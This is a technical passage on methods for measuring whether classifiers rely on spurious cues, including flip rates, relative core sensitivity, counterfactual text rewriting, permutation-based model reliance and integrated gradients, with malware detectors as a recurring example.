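Naive baselines and dataset measures show how much opportunity a model has to rely on a cue. Whether it does depends partly on how easily it can learn the cue and the task. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) replaced the backgrounds in Waterbirds with noise. The mutual information between the recorded background type and the label stayed the same, even though the images no longer showed the backgrounds. Their alternative measure, the Bayes factor *K*, compares trained models to account for how easily the cue and the task can be learned.

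A model may mostly do the task properly even when a naive baseline scores well. Srikanth and Rudinger took 600 examples that a simple baseline had classified correctly and edited the context so that the right answer changed, leaving the sentence containing the clues as it was. A model that used only that sentence would have repeated its old answer and usually been wrong, but the full model was right about 74 percent of the time. Its accuracy was only 42 percent when the answer changed from "neutral" to "true", so the clues may still have had some influence.

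Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated a similar test. They replaced one part of an input, such as the premise, with the same part of a randomly chosen example and counted how often the model's answer changed. They tested only cases where the model had found a relationship between the two parts, since a random replacement should usually remove it. Across ten datasets, models did not always rely on the correlations that partial-input baselines revealed, and how much they relied on them depended mainly on the dataset.

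Interpreting the similar scores of SIM and the Android detectors requires a test of this kind. A useful first step would be to compare the detectors' recall on malware that SIM catches with their recall on malware that it misses. If Drebin caught both groups equally well, it would probably not depend heavily on the information SIM uses. A large difference would be harder to interpret, because some malware may be hard for any detector to catch.

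A more decisive test would change the cues in apps that the detectors classify correctly. Researchers could give malicious apps package names typical of benign ones, and vice versa, then confirm that the apps still behave the same way. Some detectors may not use package names but still detect the libraries those names belong to, so a second test should add library code that never runs. The researchers should also run SIM on the renamed apps. If SIM's predictions changed often and Drebin's rarely did, reliance on package names would not explain why Drebin's F1 score is similar to SIM's.

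## Changing the spurious part of an input

Giving an app new package names and running the detector again is an intervention. If the output changes while the rest of the input stays the same, the model must use the part that changed. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the model ignores that part, because the change may have been too small to affect the output, or another cue may carry the same information.

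### Flip rate and change in probability

The flip rate is the share of correctly classified inputs whose predicted class changes after the intervention:

flip rate = correctly classified inputs whose predicted class changes / all correctly classified inputs

Many classifiers also produce a probability for each class, which can move without changing the prediction. The mean change in predicted probability is

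mean change = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*p*(*x*ᵢ′) − *p*(*x*ᵢ)]

where *x*ᵢ is an original input, *x*ᵢ′ is its edited version and *p* is the probability of the class of interest.

In an invented example, four benign programs contain a string that is common in benign software. A detector gives them malware probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40. Without the string, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.65, so the mean change is 0.225. If the detector flags programs at 0.5 or above, two of the four predictions change, so the flip rate is 50 percent. With a threshold of 0.7, it would be zero. The flip rate therefore depends on the detector's threshold, unlike the mean change, which describes the underlying model. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the mean, so it is useful to report the mean absolute change too.

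The flip rate also depends on which inputs a model classifies correctly. If a detector is right only about easy programs, its predictions may be hard to change for that reason alone. *HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) dealt with this by comparing pairs of ship classifiers on the images that both got right. It also checked flip rates against planted shortcuts, and the two agreed well.

### Core accuracy, spurious accuracy and RCS

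Singla and colleagues used random noise as their intervention, since it can be added to any photograph. Each test image had a mask marking its core region, based on the internal features that crowd workers had judged to be part of the object. The masks often missed the object's edges, so the researchers enlarged them. They treated everything outside the enlarged mask as spurious, partly because workers had found specific spurious features for only 357 of the 1,000 classes. They then measured accuracy on two corrupted versions of each image:

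- Core accuracy uses *x* + σ*z*(1 − *c*), which adds noise outside the core region.
- Spurious accuracy uses *x* + σ*zc*, which adds noise inside it.

Here *c* is the mask, with values near 1 in the core region and near 0 elsewhere, *z* is random noise drawn separately for each pixel, and σ sets the strength of the noise (0.25 in the paper's tests). Core accuracy is high if the model can classify images correctly from the object alone, and spurious accuracy is high if it can do so when noise obscures the object.

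The difference between the two is hard to compare across models, because some models tolerate noise better than others. A model that noise hardly affects will have a small gap wherever the noise goes. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) therefore divides the gap by the largest gap possible for a model with the same average accuracy under noise:

RCS = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 min(*a*, 1 − *a*))

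where *a* is the mean of the two accuracies. To see where the denominator comes from, hold *a* fixed, so that the two accuracies must add up to 2*a*. The gap is largest when core accuracy is as high as possible.

- If *a* is at most 0.5, core accuracy can take the whole sum, 2*a*, leaving spurious accuracy at 0. The gap is then 2*a*.
- If *a* is at least 0.5, core accuracy can only reach 1, leaving spurious accuracy at 2*a* − 1. The gap is then 2(1 − *a*).

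The largest possible gap is always the smaller of these two expressions, 2 min(*a*, 1 − *a*). RCS is 1 when the gap reaches this maximum, 0 when noise lowers accuracy equally in both regions, and negative when noise outside the object lowers it more.

One network that Singla and colleagues trained normally had a core accuracy of 52.02 percent and a spurious accuracy of 12.12 percent. Their mean is 32.07 percent, so the largest possible gap between the two is 64.14 points. The actual gap is 39.90 points, so RCS is 39.90/64.14 ≈ 0.62. The published score, an average over four training runs, is 0.624.

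Dividing the accuracy gap by the largest possible gap can change which model looks better. CLIP ResNet-101 had accuracies of 59.73 and 38.00 percent, a gap of about 22 points. Wide ResNet-50 had accuracies of 93.36 and 81.40 percent, a gap of about 12 points. But the largest possible gap was about 98 points for CLIP ResNet-101 and 25 points for Wide ResNet-50, so their RCS values were 0.22 and 0.47.

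### Results for 42 image models

In 2022, Singla and colleagues scored 42 models that others had trained. Average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks, which process an image through small neighbourhoods of pixels, and 0.23 for transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. The researchers concluded that transformers relied more on spurious features.

As mentioned earlier, adversarially trained networks had a lower average RCS, but the difference depended on how strong the training was. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored 0.46 after ordinary training, 0.48 after training against small adversarial changes and 0.31 after training against larger ones. ResNet-18 followed the same pattern.

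EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 had nearly the same accuracy on clean images (87.18 and 87.55 percent), but their core accuracies were 91.16 and 81.93 percent. Singla and colleagues use this nine-point difference to show that ordinary accuracy is not enough to describe a model. They are right, but most of the difference seems to come from tolerance of noise. EfficientNet-B4 also did much better when the noise covered the object (82.32 percent against 67.70), and the two models' RCS values were fairly close (0.33 and 0.28).

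RCS has a weakness of its own when models are accurate. If *a* is above 0.5, the formula is equivalent to

RCS = (error with core noise − error with spurious noise) / (sum of the two errors)

These errors include images that the model gets wrong without any noise, which add to the denominator but not to the gap. Swin-S, a transformer, misclassified 6.42 percent of the clean images. Noise outside the object raised this by 0.46 percentage points and noise on the object by 4.36, so most of the denominator came from errors unrelated to the noise. Swin-S had an RCS of 0.22, less than half of ResNet-50's 0.46. If we instead divide the gap by the total increase in errors from noise, Swin-S scores 0.81 and ResNet-50 scores 0.63. The low average for transformers may therefore be partly due to the formula.

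Singla and colleagues also trained networks to rely less on the surroundings by adding noise outside the core region and penalizing sensitivity to changes there. Together, these raised RCS from 0.624 to 0.759 without lowering accuracy on clean images. But the test used the same kind of noise as the training, in nearly the same places, so the networks may have learned to cope with noisy backgrounds rather than to ignore backgrounds in general. The penalty alone, which involved no noise, raised RCS only to 0.633, an increase well within the variation between runs.

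### Newer evidence on training and architecture

More recent work puts less weight on architecture and more on how a model was trained. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one type of visual information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. They shuffled pieces of the image to disrupt shape, smoothed it to remove texture and made it grey to remove colour. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 28 percent of its original accuracy when they shuffled a fine grid of pieces. The same architecture kept 62 percent with a modern training method, compared with 65 percent for a newer convolutional network and 76 percent for human participants.

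These features are not necessarily spurious, since shape usually helps define an object. The result still matters for comparisons like the 2022 one, where architecture and training method varied together. Singla and colleagues noticed that most of their transformers had been trained on heavily altered images, and suggested this as a possible reason for the low scores.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, compared training methods within a single transformer architecture and found that they had a substantial effect on reliance. This kind of transformer divides an image into 196 square patches and can also process an incomplete set. Kang and colleagues removed one patch at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. They then calculated two ratios, using a box drawn around the object:

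- The average index is the mean fall for patches outside the box divided by the mean fall for patches inside it.
- The maximum index is the largest fall outside the box divided by the largest fall inside it.

Suppose that removing a patch lowers the probability by 0.004 on average inside the box and by 0.001 on average outside it. One outside patch contains a watermark, and removing it lowers the probability by 0.12, twice the largest drop inside the box. The average index is 0.25, which suggests little reliance on the surroundings, but the maximum index is 2 because of the watermark. Kang and colleagues found that watermarks were a common source of high scores. Both indices can miss a cue that covers several patches, such as a stretch of water, because removing one patch leaves the others in place.

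*Corner Cases* (2025) instead varies the size and position of the object, against backgrounds that suggest a different object. Every architecture tested performed worst when the object was 56 or 84 pixels wide. When it was 112 pixels wide and filled a quarter of the image, its position mattered less. But shrinking an object also removes detail, so a fall in accuracy reflects both the background's influence and the loss of core information.

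### Rewriting texts with UNMASK

Noise is of little use for text, because random letters would make a sentence unreadable. *UNMASK* uses counterfactual texts, which are versions of real texts rewritten to remove a cue while keeping the correct label. The main experiment used MNLI, a natural language inference dataset similar to SNLI, and two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, whose shortcuts earlier researchers had already studied. It had three stages:

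1. **Proposing cues.** GPT-4o read batches of training examples without their labels and suggested surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation". It wrote each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. After removing faulty and duplicate patterns, the pipeline reduced 625 suggestions to 172. It kept patterns that were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, then selected the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.
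2. **Screening.** The pipeline checked whether each cue drew the model towards its usual label even on examples where that label was wrong.
3. **Verifying.** GPT-4o rewrote texts to remove the pattern with as few changes as possible. The code from the first stage confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the label still applied. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. The pipeline counted a pattern as a shortcut if the rewriting lowered the probability of the usual label by more than three percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant.

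All ten patterns passed screening for both models, but only nine passed verification for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Without the rewritten texts, an evaluator would have concluded, without enough evidence, that RoBERTa relied on the other four. Word overlap had the largest effect on BERT. When the premise and hypothesis no longer shared more than two words, the probability of "true" fell by 15.0 points. Removing negations from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "false" by 7.9 points.

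The test did not show that either model relied on the pattern most strongly associated with a label. When the premise contained a word like "always" and the hypothesis a word like "never", the odds that the answer was "false" were ten times as high as otherwise. The finding that neither model relied on this pattern is uncertain because there were only 27 usable pairs of texts for it, compared with 421 for negation. Rewriting lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, nearly as much as for negation, but a test with 27 pairs would detect an effect of that size only about a third of the time.

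Rewriting can also change the correct answer. A human reviewer found that five of 50 accepted MNLI rewrites had drifted from the original label, for example by replacing "never" with "rarely". A perfect classifier would lower the probability of the old label after such a change. If a tenth of the rewrites changed the answer completely, this could produce an average fall of ten points, as large as about half of the measured effects. The true contribution is probably smaller, since the five cases were borderline and RoBERTa responded very little to three of the patterns when given the same rewritten texts as BERT.

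None of the 13 patterns tested on two sets of film reviews passed verification. The patterns were words such as "excellent" and "terrible", which are part of what makes a review positive or negative. A rewrite that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to express the same opinion in other words, and BERT's predictions hardly changed on such rewrites.

The results for toxic online comments are harder to interpret. All ten patterns passed verification for both models, including mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation, which are clearly spurious. But the largest effect, 66.8 points for BERT, came from insults such as "idiot", which many people would consider part of what makes a comment toxic. Verification does not show whether such a pattern is spurious. The pipeline also removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, so each figure is an upper limit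 on the effect of one pattern. When it removed only one at a time, exclamations no longer passed for BERT.

### Generating edited images

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, used an image generator to make edits that are more realistic than added noise. The generator has thousands of internal settings, many of which control one visible property, such as the shape of a face or the lighting. Their tool, Detect, generates an image and finds the settings that most affect the classifier's score. It changes these settings one at a time and records which changes lower the score by more than 40 percent. A vision-language model then compares the images before and after each change and labels the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. The relevance ratio is the share of influential settings that control something relevant.

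Chen and colleagues tested two models that recognize whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses.

| | ResNet-50 | SWAG ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Generated images affected by a relevant change | 329 | 55 |
| Generated images affected by an irrelevant change | 86 | 113 |
| Relevance ratio | 0.65 | 0.41 |

Irrelevant features that influenced ResNet-50 included eyebrow height and clothing, while the transformer SWAG ViT responded more to lighting and the outline of the face. This difference did not show in their accuracy, which was similar. But the ratio of relevant to irrelevant changes that affected each model exaggerates the difference in spurious reliance. SWAG ViT responded to about a third more irrelevant changes than ResNet-50, but its ratio was lower mostly because it responded to about a sixth as many relevant ones.

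The settings do not separate properties perfectly, so changing someone's glasses may also change their eyebrows. Chen and colleagues counted such mixed changes as relevant, which could hide some reliance on spurious features. The method also needs a generator that can produce realistic examples, and they tested it only on pictures.

### When the score reflects the edit

A model's output may change after an edit because the edited input is unlike anything in its training data. For example, covering an image's background with a grey rectangle removes the background, but the rectangle itself may affect the output. Kang and colleagues avoid this problem by removing patches instead of painting over them, which works only for models that accept incomplete inputs.

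For other models, a control edit can help separate the effect of the changed feature from the effect of the editing itself. Mohammad and Younis divided pictures of ships into six parts and replaced parts of one ship with the corresponding parts of another. Pasting leaves visible seams, so they repeated each swap with a ship of the same type, which leaves similar seams but should not change the answer. Replacing a part with one from a different type of ship changed whether the classifier was correct 18 percent of the time on average. Subtracting the effect of same-type swaps left 6 percentage points, so about two thirds of the apparent reliance had nothing to do with the type of ship.

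The subtraction assumes that both kinds of swap leave equally disruptive traces. As a partial check, Mohammad and Younis used donor ships with poorly matched shapes. This made the seams worse, but the corrected share of sensitivity due to the hull stayed between 0.50 and 0.52.

They also found that a flipped prediction does not always follow the new cue. In the full test, the hull accounted for 46 percent of the classifier's corrected sensitivity, but when they gave a ship the hull of another type, the classifier predicted the hull's type only 4.8 percent of the time. It predicted the type shown by the rest of the ship in 73 percent of cases and a third type in the others. A malware detector has only two classes, so every flip looks like it follows the cue, even if the edit only disrupted the classification. Control edits therefore matter more for malware than for ships.

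An edit meant to change a spurious feature can also change core features. Burgert and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much texture and shape remained after each edit to 800 images. The filter they chose for removing texture left 52 percent of the texture score and 80 percent of the shape score. A simple blur left only 19 percent of the texture score but also only 36 percent of the shape score, so a drop in accuracy after blurring could be due to either loss.

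When two edits are compared, one may have a larger effect because it is a stronger edit. In *CI-JEPA*, Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026) measured how far a network's internal representation of a flower moved when they covered the flower's centre, and divided this by the movement when they altered the background. The ratio was 1.56 when they blurred the background and 1.27 when they tinted it. They warn that the strength of an edit, the area it covers and the traces it leaves could all contribute to such differences. RCS has a similar limitation, because dividing by the largest possible gap adjusts for general tolerance of noise but not for area, and the background may cover far more of the image than the object does.

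### Edited programs must keep their behaviour

Changing the background of a bird photo does not change which bird it shows, but changing one byte of a program can stop it from running. A malware sample that no longer works is no longer malicious, so a detector that changes its answer may be right. An edited program is therefore a valid test only if it still runs and does what the original did. As with the rewritten texts, researchers need to verify both that the intended cue has changed and that the label still applies.

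An evaluator can check this in several steps:

1. Compare the two files and confirm that they differ only in the intended part.
2. Confirm that the operating system loads the edited file and that it starts normally.
3. Run both versions several times in the same sandbox, with the same inputs and settings, and compare their activity involving files, processes, the network and the registry.
4. Compare repeated runs of the original with one another. Programs often create random file names or depend on timing, so the edited version only has to stay within the original's normal variation.

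Matching traces are weak evidence of matching behaviour if the program did almost nothing in the sandbox, as often happened in the tests by Dambra and colleagues. Two inactive programs will always appear to match. Evaluators should leave out such pairs or find conditions in which the original is active. The first step helps somewhat, because if the code and all the data it reads are identical, the behaviour should be too, unless the program inspects its own file. Benign programs are easier to check because they are safe to run and often come with tests written by their developers.

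An edit that preserves a program's behaviour may still change more than one feature. Altering a signed Windows program usually invalidates its signature, and an Android app must be re-signed after any change before a phone will install it. A detector could react to the signature instead of the cue. The control, like the same-type ship swap, is a copy that has gone through the same processing, including the new signature, with the cue unchanged. The effect of the cue is the difference between the detector's responses to the control and the edited copy.

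Changing the list of features that a detector receives is much simpler than changing the program itself, because no one has to edit or run the program. In the earlier example of a linear detector, setting the error-log feature to 0 raises the app's score from 0.3 to 2.1, so the detector flags it. If the app is benign, this counts as a flip, and the score changes by the size of the feature's weight. However, the new list may combine features in a way that could not occur in a working program, such as a call to the camera without any of the code that makes the call. The detector's response to an impossible program is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

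Behaviour traces fall between the two cases. A recorded trace does not have to run, but a real program should be able to produce it. Kaya and colleagues found application names that were typical of one sandbox. An evaluator could measure the flip rate for that cue by replacing each of these names, everywhere it occurs in a trace, with the name of an equally ordinary application. Replacing other application names in the same way would show how much of the effect comes from the unfamiliar name alone.

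## Shuffling a feature or averaging it out

Most malware features come in a table, with a row for each program and a column for each feature. An evaluator can randomly shuffle one column, so that each program gets another program's value for that feature, and measure how much the detector's error rises. Leo Breiman introduced this method in 2001 for random forests, but it works for any model that takes a table as input.

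### Model reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define model reliance (MR) as a ratio:

MR = error after shuffling the feature / original error

If a detector's error rises from 5 to 20 percent, MR is 4. The difference between the two errors, 15 points, is an alternative score that can rank detectors differently. A second detector whose error rises from 0.5 to 5 percent has an MR of 10 but a difference of only 4.5 points. Fisher and colleagues chose the ratio because it can be compared across problems with different scales, but they note that the difference is more stable when errors are small. Malware detectors often have small errors, so it makes sense to report both.

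The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance. Fisher and colleagues instead average over every pair of examples, taking the feature from one and everything else from the other. With 1,000 programs, that makes 999,000 combinations. Another version, which requires less computation, splits the data in half and swaps the feature between the halves.

MR also depends on how common the feature is. If a fraction *q* of programs have a mark, shuffling changes the mark's value in about 2*q*(1 − *q*) of them, which is half of the programs when *q* is 50 percent and about 2 percent when *q* is 1 percent. Shuffling a mark found in 1 percent of programs can therefore raise the error by at most about two percentage points. The flip rate doesn't have this limit if the evaluator edits every program.

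An MR of 1 means that shuffling did not change the error, and an MR below 1 means that the model did better without the feature's real values. This can happen when a model has learned a correlation that is reversed in the test data. For example, in the test where Chow and colleagues swapped the markets of benign and malicious apps, shuffling the features that reveal the market would probably have lowered Drebin's error.

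### The range among equally good models

MR describes one model, but other models may be just as accurate and rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore define model class reliance as the range of MR among all models of a chosen type whose error is within a small margin, ε, of a reference model's:

[min MR(*f*), max MR(*f*)] over all models *f* with error(*f*) ≤ error(reference) + ε

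If the top of the range is close to 1, no accurate model of that type relies much on the feature. If the bottom is well above 1, every accurate model of that type relies on it substantially. If the range is wide and starts near 1, a model can be accurate without relying much on the feature, so switching to a less dependent model may reduce accuracy only slightly.

Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They could not examine COMPAS itself, so they trained models to predict its scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and allowed a margin of about a tenth of the error.

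| Shuffled features | MR of the reference model | Range among accurate models |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Some accurate models did not use race or sex, but every accurate model needed the other three features. Applying these ranges to COMPAS means assuming that at least one of the accurate models relies on each set of features as much as COMPAS does.

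For malware, a high minimum could come from the dataset. If the benign apps come from Google Play and the malware from Chinese markets, every highly accurate detector may have to use the market, even though recognizing malicious behaviour does not require it. A minimum near 1 can also be misleading, because the model that achieves it may have switched to another spurious feature. The range is also hard to compute. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear models and for models that compare each case with a set of reference cases, but leave the problem open for neural networks.

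### The error that a useless cue adds

Instead of shuffling a feature, an evaluator can average the model's output over the feature's possible values. Tanaka and colleagues use this to show how much error a spurious feature adds at deployment. Let *f* be the model's output, which depends on the core part *c* and the spurious part *s*, and let *g* be the average of *f* over the values of *s* that occur at deployment with the same *c*. The model's error for a label *y* can then be split in two:

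*f* − *y* = (*g* − *y*) + (*f* − *g*)

Squaring this gives the two squared terms plus 2(*g* − *y*)(*f* − *g*). By the definition of a spurious feature, *s* carries no information about *y* at deployment once *c* is known. For any fixed *c*, then, *f* and *y* vary independently, and the average of the product is the product of the averages. The average of *f* − *g* is zero, because *g* is the average of *f*, so the product disappears:

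E[(*f* − *y*)²] = E[(*g* − *y*)²] + E[(*f* − *g*)²]

Here E is the average over deployment data. The total error is the error of the model with the spurious feature averaged out, plus the mean squared variation the feature causes.

Suppose a detector gives programs with equally suspicious code a score of 0.8 if they have a cue and 0.4 if they don't, and half of them have it. The average score is 0.6, and every score is 0.2 away from it, so the added error is 0.2² = 0.04. If 60 percent of each group is malware, the mean squared error is 0.28, compared with 0.24 if every score were 0.6. If only one program in ten had the cue, the added error would be 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4² = 0.0144.

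An evaluator can calculate the added error without labels, using only the detector's scores with and without the cue and the cue's frequency at deployment. Shuffling the cue would not have revealed this error, because the cue is already unrelated to the label in these programs. The squared error stays at 0.28 and MR stays at 1, although the cue doubles the detector's score. MR measures how much a feature helps the model on the test data, so an evaluator should calculate it on data where the cue still predicts the label.

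The result applies to squared error, not to the share of wrong decisions. Suppose only 40 percent of the same programs are malware and the detector flags scores of 0.5 or more. It flags the half with the cue and misclassifies 50 percent of the programs. If every score were 0.6, it would flag all of them and misclassify 60 percent.

The result also requires that the cue add no information at deployment once the core part is known. Tanaka and colleagues say their own features do not meet this condition, because they mix lasting information with information that stops being useful. Many malware features, such as network addresses, also mix the two, and averaging them out would remove both.

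### Redundant cues and impossible programs

Shuffling can make an important cue look unimportant if another feature carries the same information. In a hypothetical test set, half the programs are malware, and two marks always appear together, in 90 percent of the malware and 10 percent of the benign programs. A detector labels a program malware if it has both marks and benign if it has neither, and examines the code only if it has just one. Examining the code alone would be right 85 percent of the time.

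| Change to the data | Error | MR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | |
| Shuffle either mark alone | 12.5% | 1.25 |
| Shuffle both marks together | 50% | 5 |

After one mark is shuffled, the two marks still agree in half of the programs, where the error stays at 10 percent. In the other half, the detector uses the code and has an error of 15 percent. Each mark therefore seems to matter little, even though the detector ignores the code in all of the original programs.

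Packing creates this kind of redundancy in real detectors. Mohammed and Zhang note that packers often change a program's imports, its sections and their entropy (how random their bytes look). Packers may also remove the Rich Header, a record of the tools that built the program. If an evaluator shuffles only the entropy, a detector can still recognize packing from the other features.

Like editing a feature list directly, shuffling can create impossible programs, such as a file smaller than one of its sections. Large errors on these programs can exaggerate a feature's importance. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of shuffling pregnancy status in medical data, which produces pregnant men.

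Hooker and Mentch measured the effect on simulated data with ten features of known importance. Five of the features were equally important. When two of these five had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling made them look more important than the other three in random forests and neural networks, and often more important than a feature with a larger true effect. Linear models kept the correct order because they follow the same straight line outside the data as inside it.

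A linear model that includes products of features can still predict very badly on shuffled data. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to predict house prices in Boston. Shuffling one feature, which describes land zoning, raised the squared error by about 220, more than two and a half times the variance of the prices. With a method that keeps the shuffled values realistic, the error rose by only 0.72, and two other features became the most important. Unrealistic combinations had little effect on a random forest trained on the same data, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

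There is good evidence that malware features are closely related too. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, measured the relationships between groups of features in three datasets of Windows programs. In two of them, EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the strongest correlations were among byte frequencies, byte entropy and text strings. In EMBER-2024, features of the header, the imports, the digital signature and the table that locates a file's main structures were more informative about the label in pairs than individually.

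Mohseni and colleagues studied SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among features, but their argument also applies to shuffling. They prove that if two groups of features are related, combining one group's values from one file with the other group's values from a second file produces a different distribution from that of real files. They also say that no real program would have such combinations, but the proof does not show this, since many of them could be unusual but possible.

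### Shuffling groups of features

One remedy for redundancy is to shuffle related columns together, so that each program gets the whole set of values from one other program. In the example with two marks, this raises MR from 1.25 to 5. The definition of MR allows this because the "feature" can be any set of columns. *The miniJPAS survey quasar selection V* (2025) describes this approach in astronomy, where a model combined the closely related outputs of several classifiers. The researchers shuffled each classifier's outputs as a block ten times and averaged the results.

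Group shuffling keeps the values within a group consistent with one another, but they may still conflict with the rest of the program. The score also doesn't identify which features in the group matter.

Choosing the groups is difficult for malware. The nine feature families in Mohammed and Zhang's data, which include headers, imports, strings and sequences of machine instructions, would be natural groups. But packing affects several families at once, so shuffling one family at a time would leave much of the redundancy in place. A group containing everything that packing changes would include the imports, which are also evidence of what a program does, so a high MR for that group could reflect reliance on packing, behaviour or both.

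### Shuffling conditionally on other features

Conditional shuffling swaps a feature's values only among examples that are alike in their other features, so pregnancy status, for example, would move only between women. Fisher and colleagues call the resulting ratio conditional model reliance. The shuffling avoids impossible combinations, but the ratio measures only reliance on information that the other features do not provide.

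Conditional shuffling makes the problem of redundancy worse. In the example with two marks, programs that match on the second mark always match on the first, so conditional shuffling changes nothing and MR is exactly 1 for each mark. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for Hooker and Mentch's simulated data. When the correlation between the two related features rose from 0 to 0.9, the correct conditional score for each fell from 0.167 to 0.033, although their effects on the outcome had not changed. An evaluator who wants to know whether a detector relies on packing at all should therefore shuffle the packing features as a group, conditioning only on the remaining features.

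Exact matching is rarely possible with malware. EMBER describes each program with 2,381 features, and few programs will agree on all but one of them. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the feature from the others and shuffling only the prediction errors, which works if the errors have the same distribution for every kind of example. Even then, adding a shuffled error to a prediction can produce an impossible value. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this by first converting each feature to a bell-shaped scale, then converting the result back to values within the original range. Their method suits continuous features such as entropy better than Drebin's ones and zeros. Scores also depend on the method chosen. Another realistic method they tested left the score of the Boston data's zoning feature at 54, compared with 0.72 using the bell-shaped conversion.

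Evaluators can avoid impossible programs by removing a feature and retraining. But as Fisher and colleagues point out, this compares two models and doesn't measure how much either relies on the feature. Hooker and Mentch did something similar with bicycle rental data, retraining a random forest after shuffling each feature. Temperature ranked important when they shuffled it without retraining but quite unimportant when they retrained, probably because the new model could get similar information from other features.

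### Shuffling in malware research

Malware researchers have used shuffling mainly to select or rank features. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) applied it to the EMBER features and kept those that lowered performance when shuffled. This can keep a spurious feature that helps only on data from the same source as the training data. It can also discard two redundant features if shuffling either one alone doesn't lower performance.

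*Use of Multi-CNNs for Section Analysis in Static Malware Detection* (2024) shuffled features that represent the sections of Windows programs. Two sections were especially important: ".idata", which normally lists imported functions, and ".rsrc", which holds resources such as icons. The reliance on ".rsrc" could be spurious, because icons rarely affect what a program does, or legitimate, because malware sometimes hides code among its resources. Shuffling the whole section cannot distinguish these explanations.

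*An Efficient Multi-Step Framework for Malware Packing Identification* (2022) used shuffling to rank features for recognizing packed files, and warned that shuffling correlated features can produce unrealistic combinations. Dambra and colleagues compared whole groups of malware features, but ranked them by how well they separated the classes in a random forest's decision trees. Strings and short sequences of bytes and instructions ranked highest. Network and service activity ranked low, probably because these features were missing for more than half of the malware. This low rank is weak evidence of how a detector would treat network activity in programs where the sandbox did record it.

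## Adding up attribution over spurious regions

Shuffling requires a table in which each column means the same thing for every program. Detectors such as MalConv read raw bytes, and the ten-thousandth byte may belong to an instruction in one file and an icon in another. For these detectors, researchers often use attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. They can then add up the numbers over the parts of a file that should not affect the prediction.

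### Integrated gradients

The simplest attribution methods use the gradient, which is the rate at which a model's output changes as one feature changes slightly. But the gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one feature. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the feature is the only reason the output is 1.

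Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, an input chosen to represent the absence of any signal. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradients along the way. The attribution of feature *i* is

*a*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

where *F* is the model's output, *x* is the input, *x*′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, researchers average the gradient over a number of evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5 percent of the integral. The attributions always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness, so researchers can check whether they have used enough points.

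Suppose a detector's score is 0.6*c* + 0.3*cs*, where *c* measures how suspicious the code is and *s* is 1 if the file has a spurious mark and 0 otherwise. A file with *c* = 1 and *s* = 1 scores 0.9. If both features are 0 in the baseline, integrated gradients follows a straight path on which both equal α, as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for *c* is 0.6 + 0.3α, which averages 0.75, and the gradient for *s* is 0.3α, which averages 0.15. These averages are the attributions, so the mark gets one sixth of the total. But removing the mark would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.6, a fall of one third. The two results differ because integrated gradients splits the joint effect of 0.3 equally between the code and the mark, while removing the mark eliminates all of it.

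The two approaches can disagree completely. In another example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two features, whose values are 1 and 3. With a baseline of 0 for both, the first feature is smaller along the whole path, so it gets all the attribution and the second gets none. Yet setting the second feature to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so an attribution of zero does not prove that a model ignores a feature. An older method, Shapley-Shubik, switches the features on in every possible order and averages the results, which gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

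### The choice of baseline

Attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the first example had the mark but no suspicious code, the code would get the full 0.9 and the mark would get 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces a model output near zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that with a baseline of zeros, features at or near zero get almost no attribution, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. A black object would hardly appear in the results, even if the model relied on it heavily.

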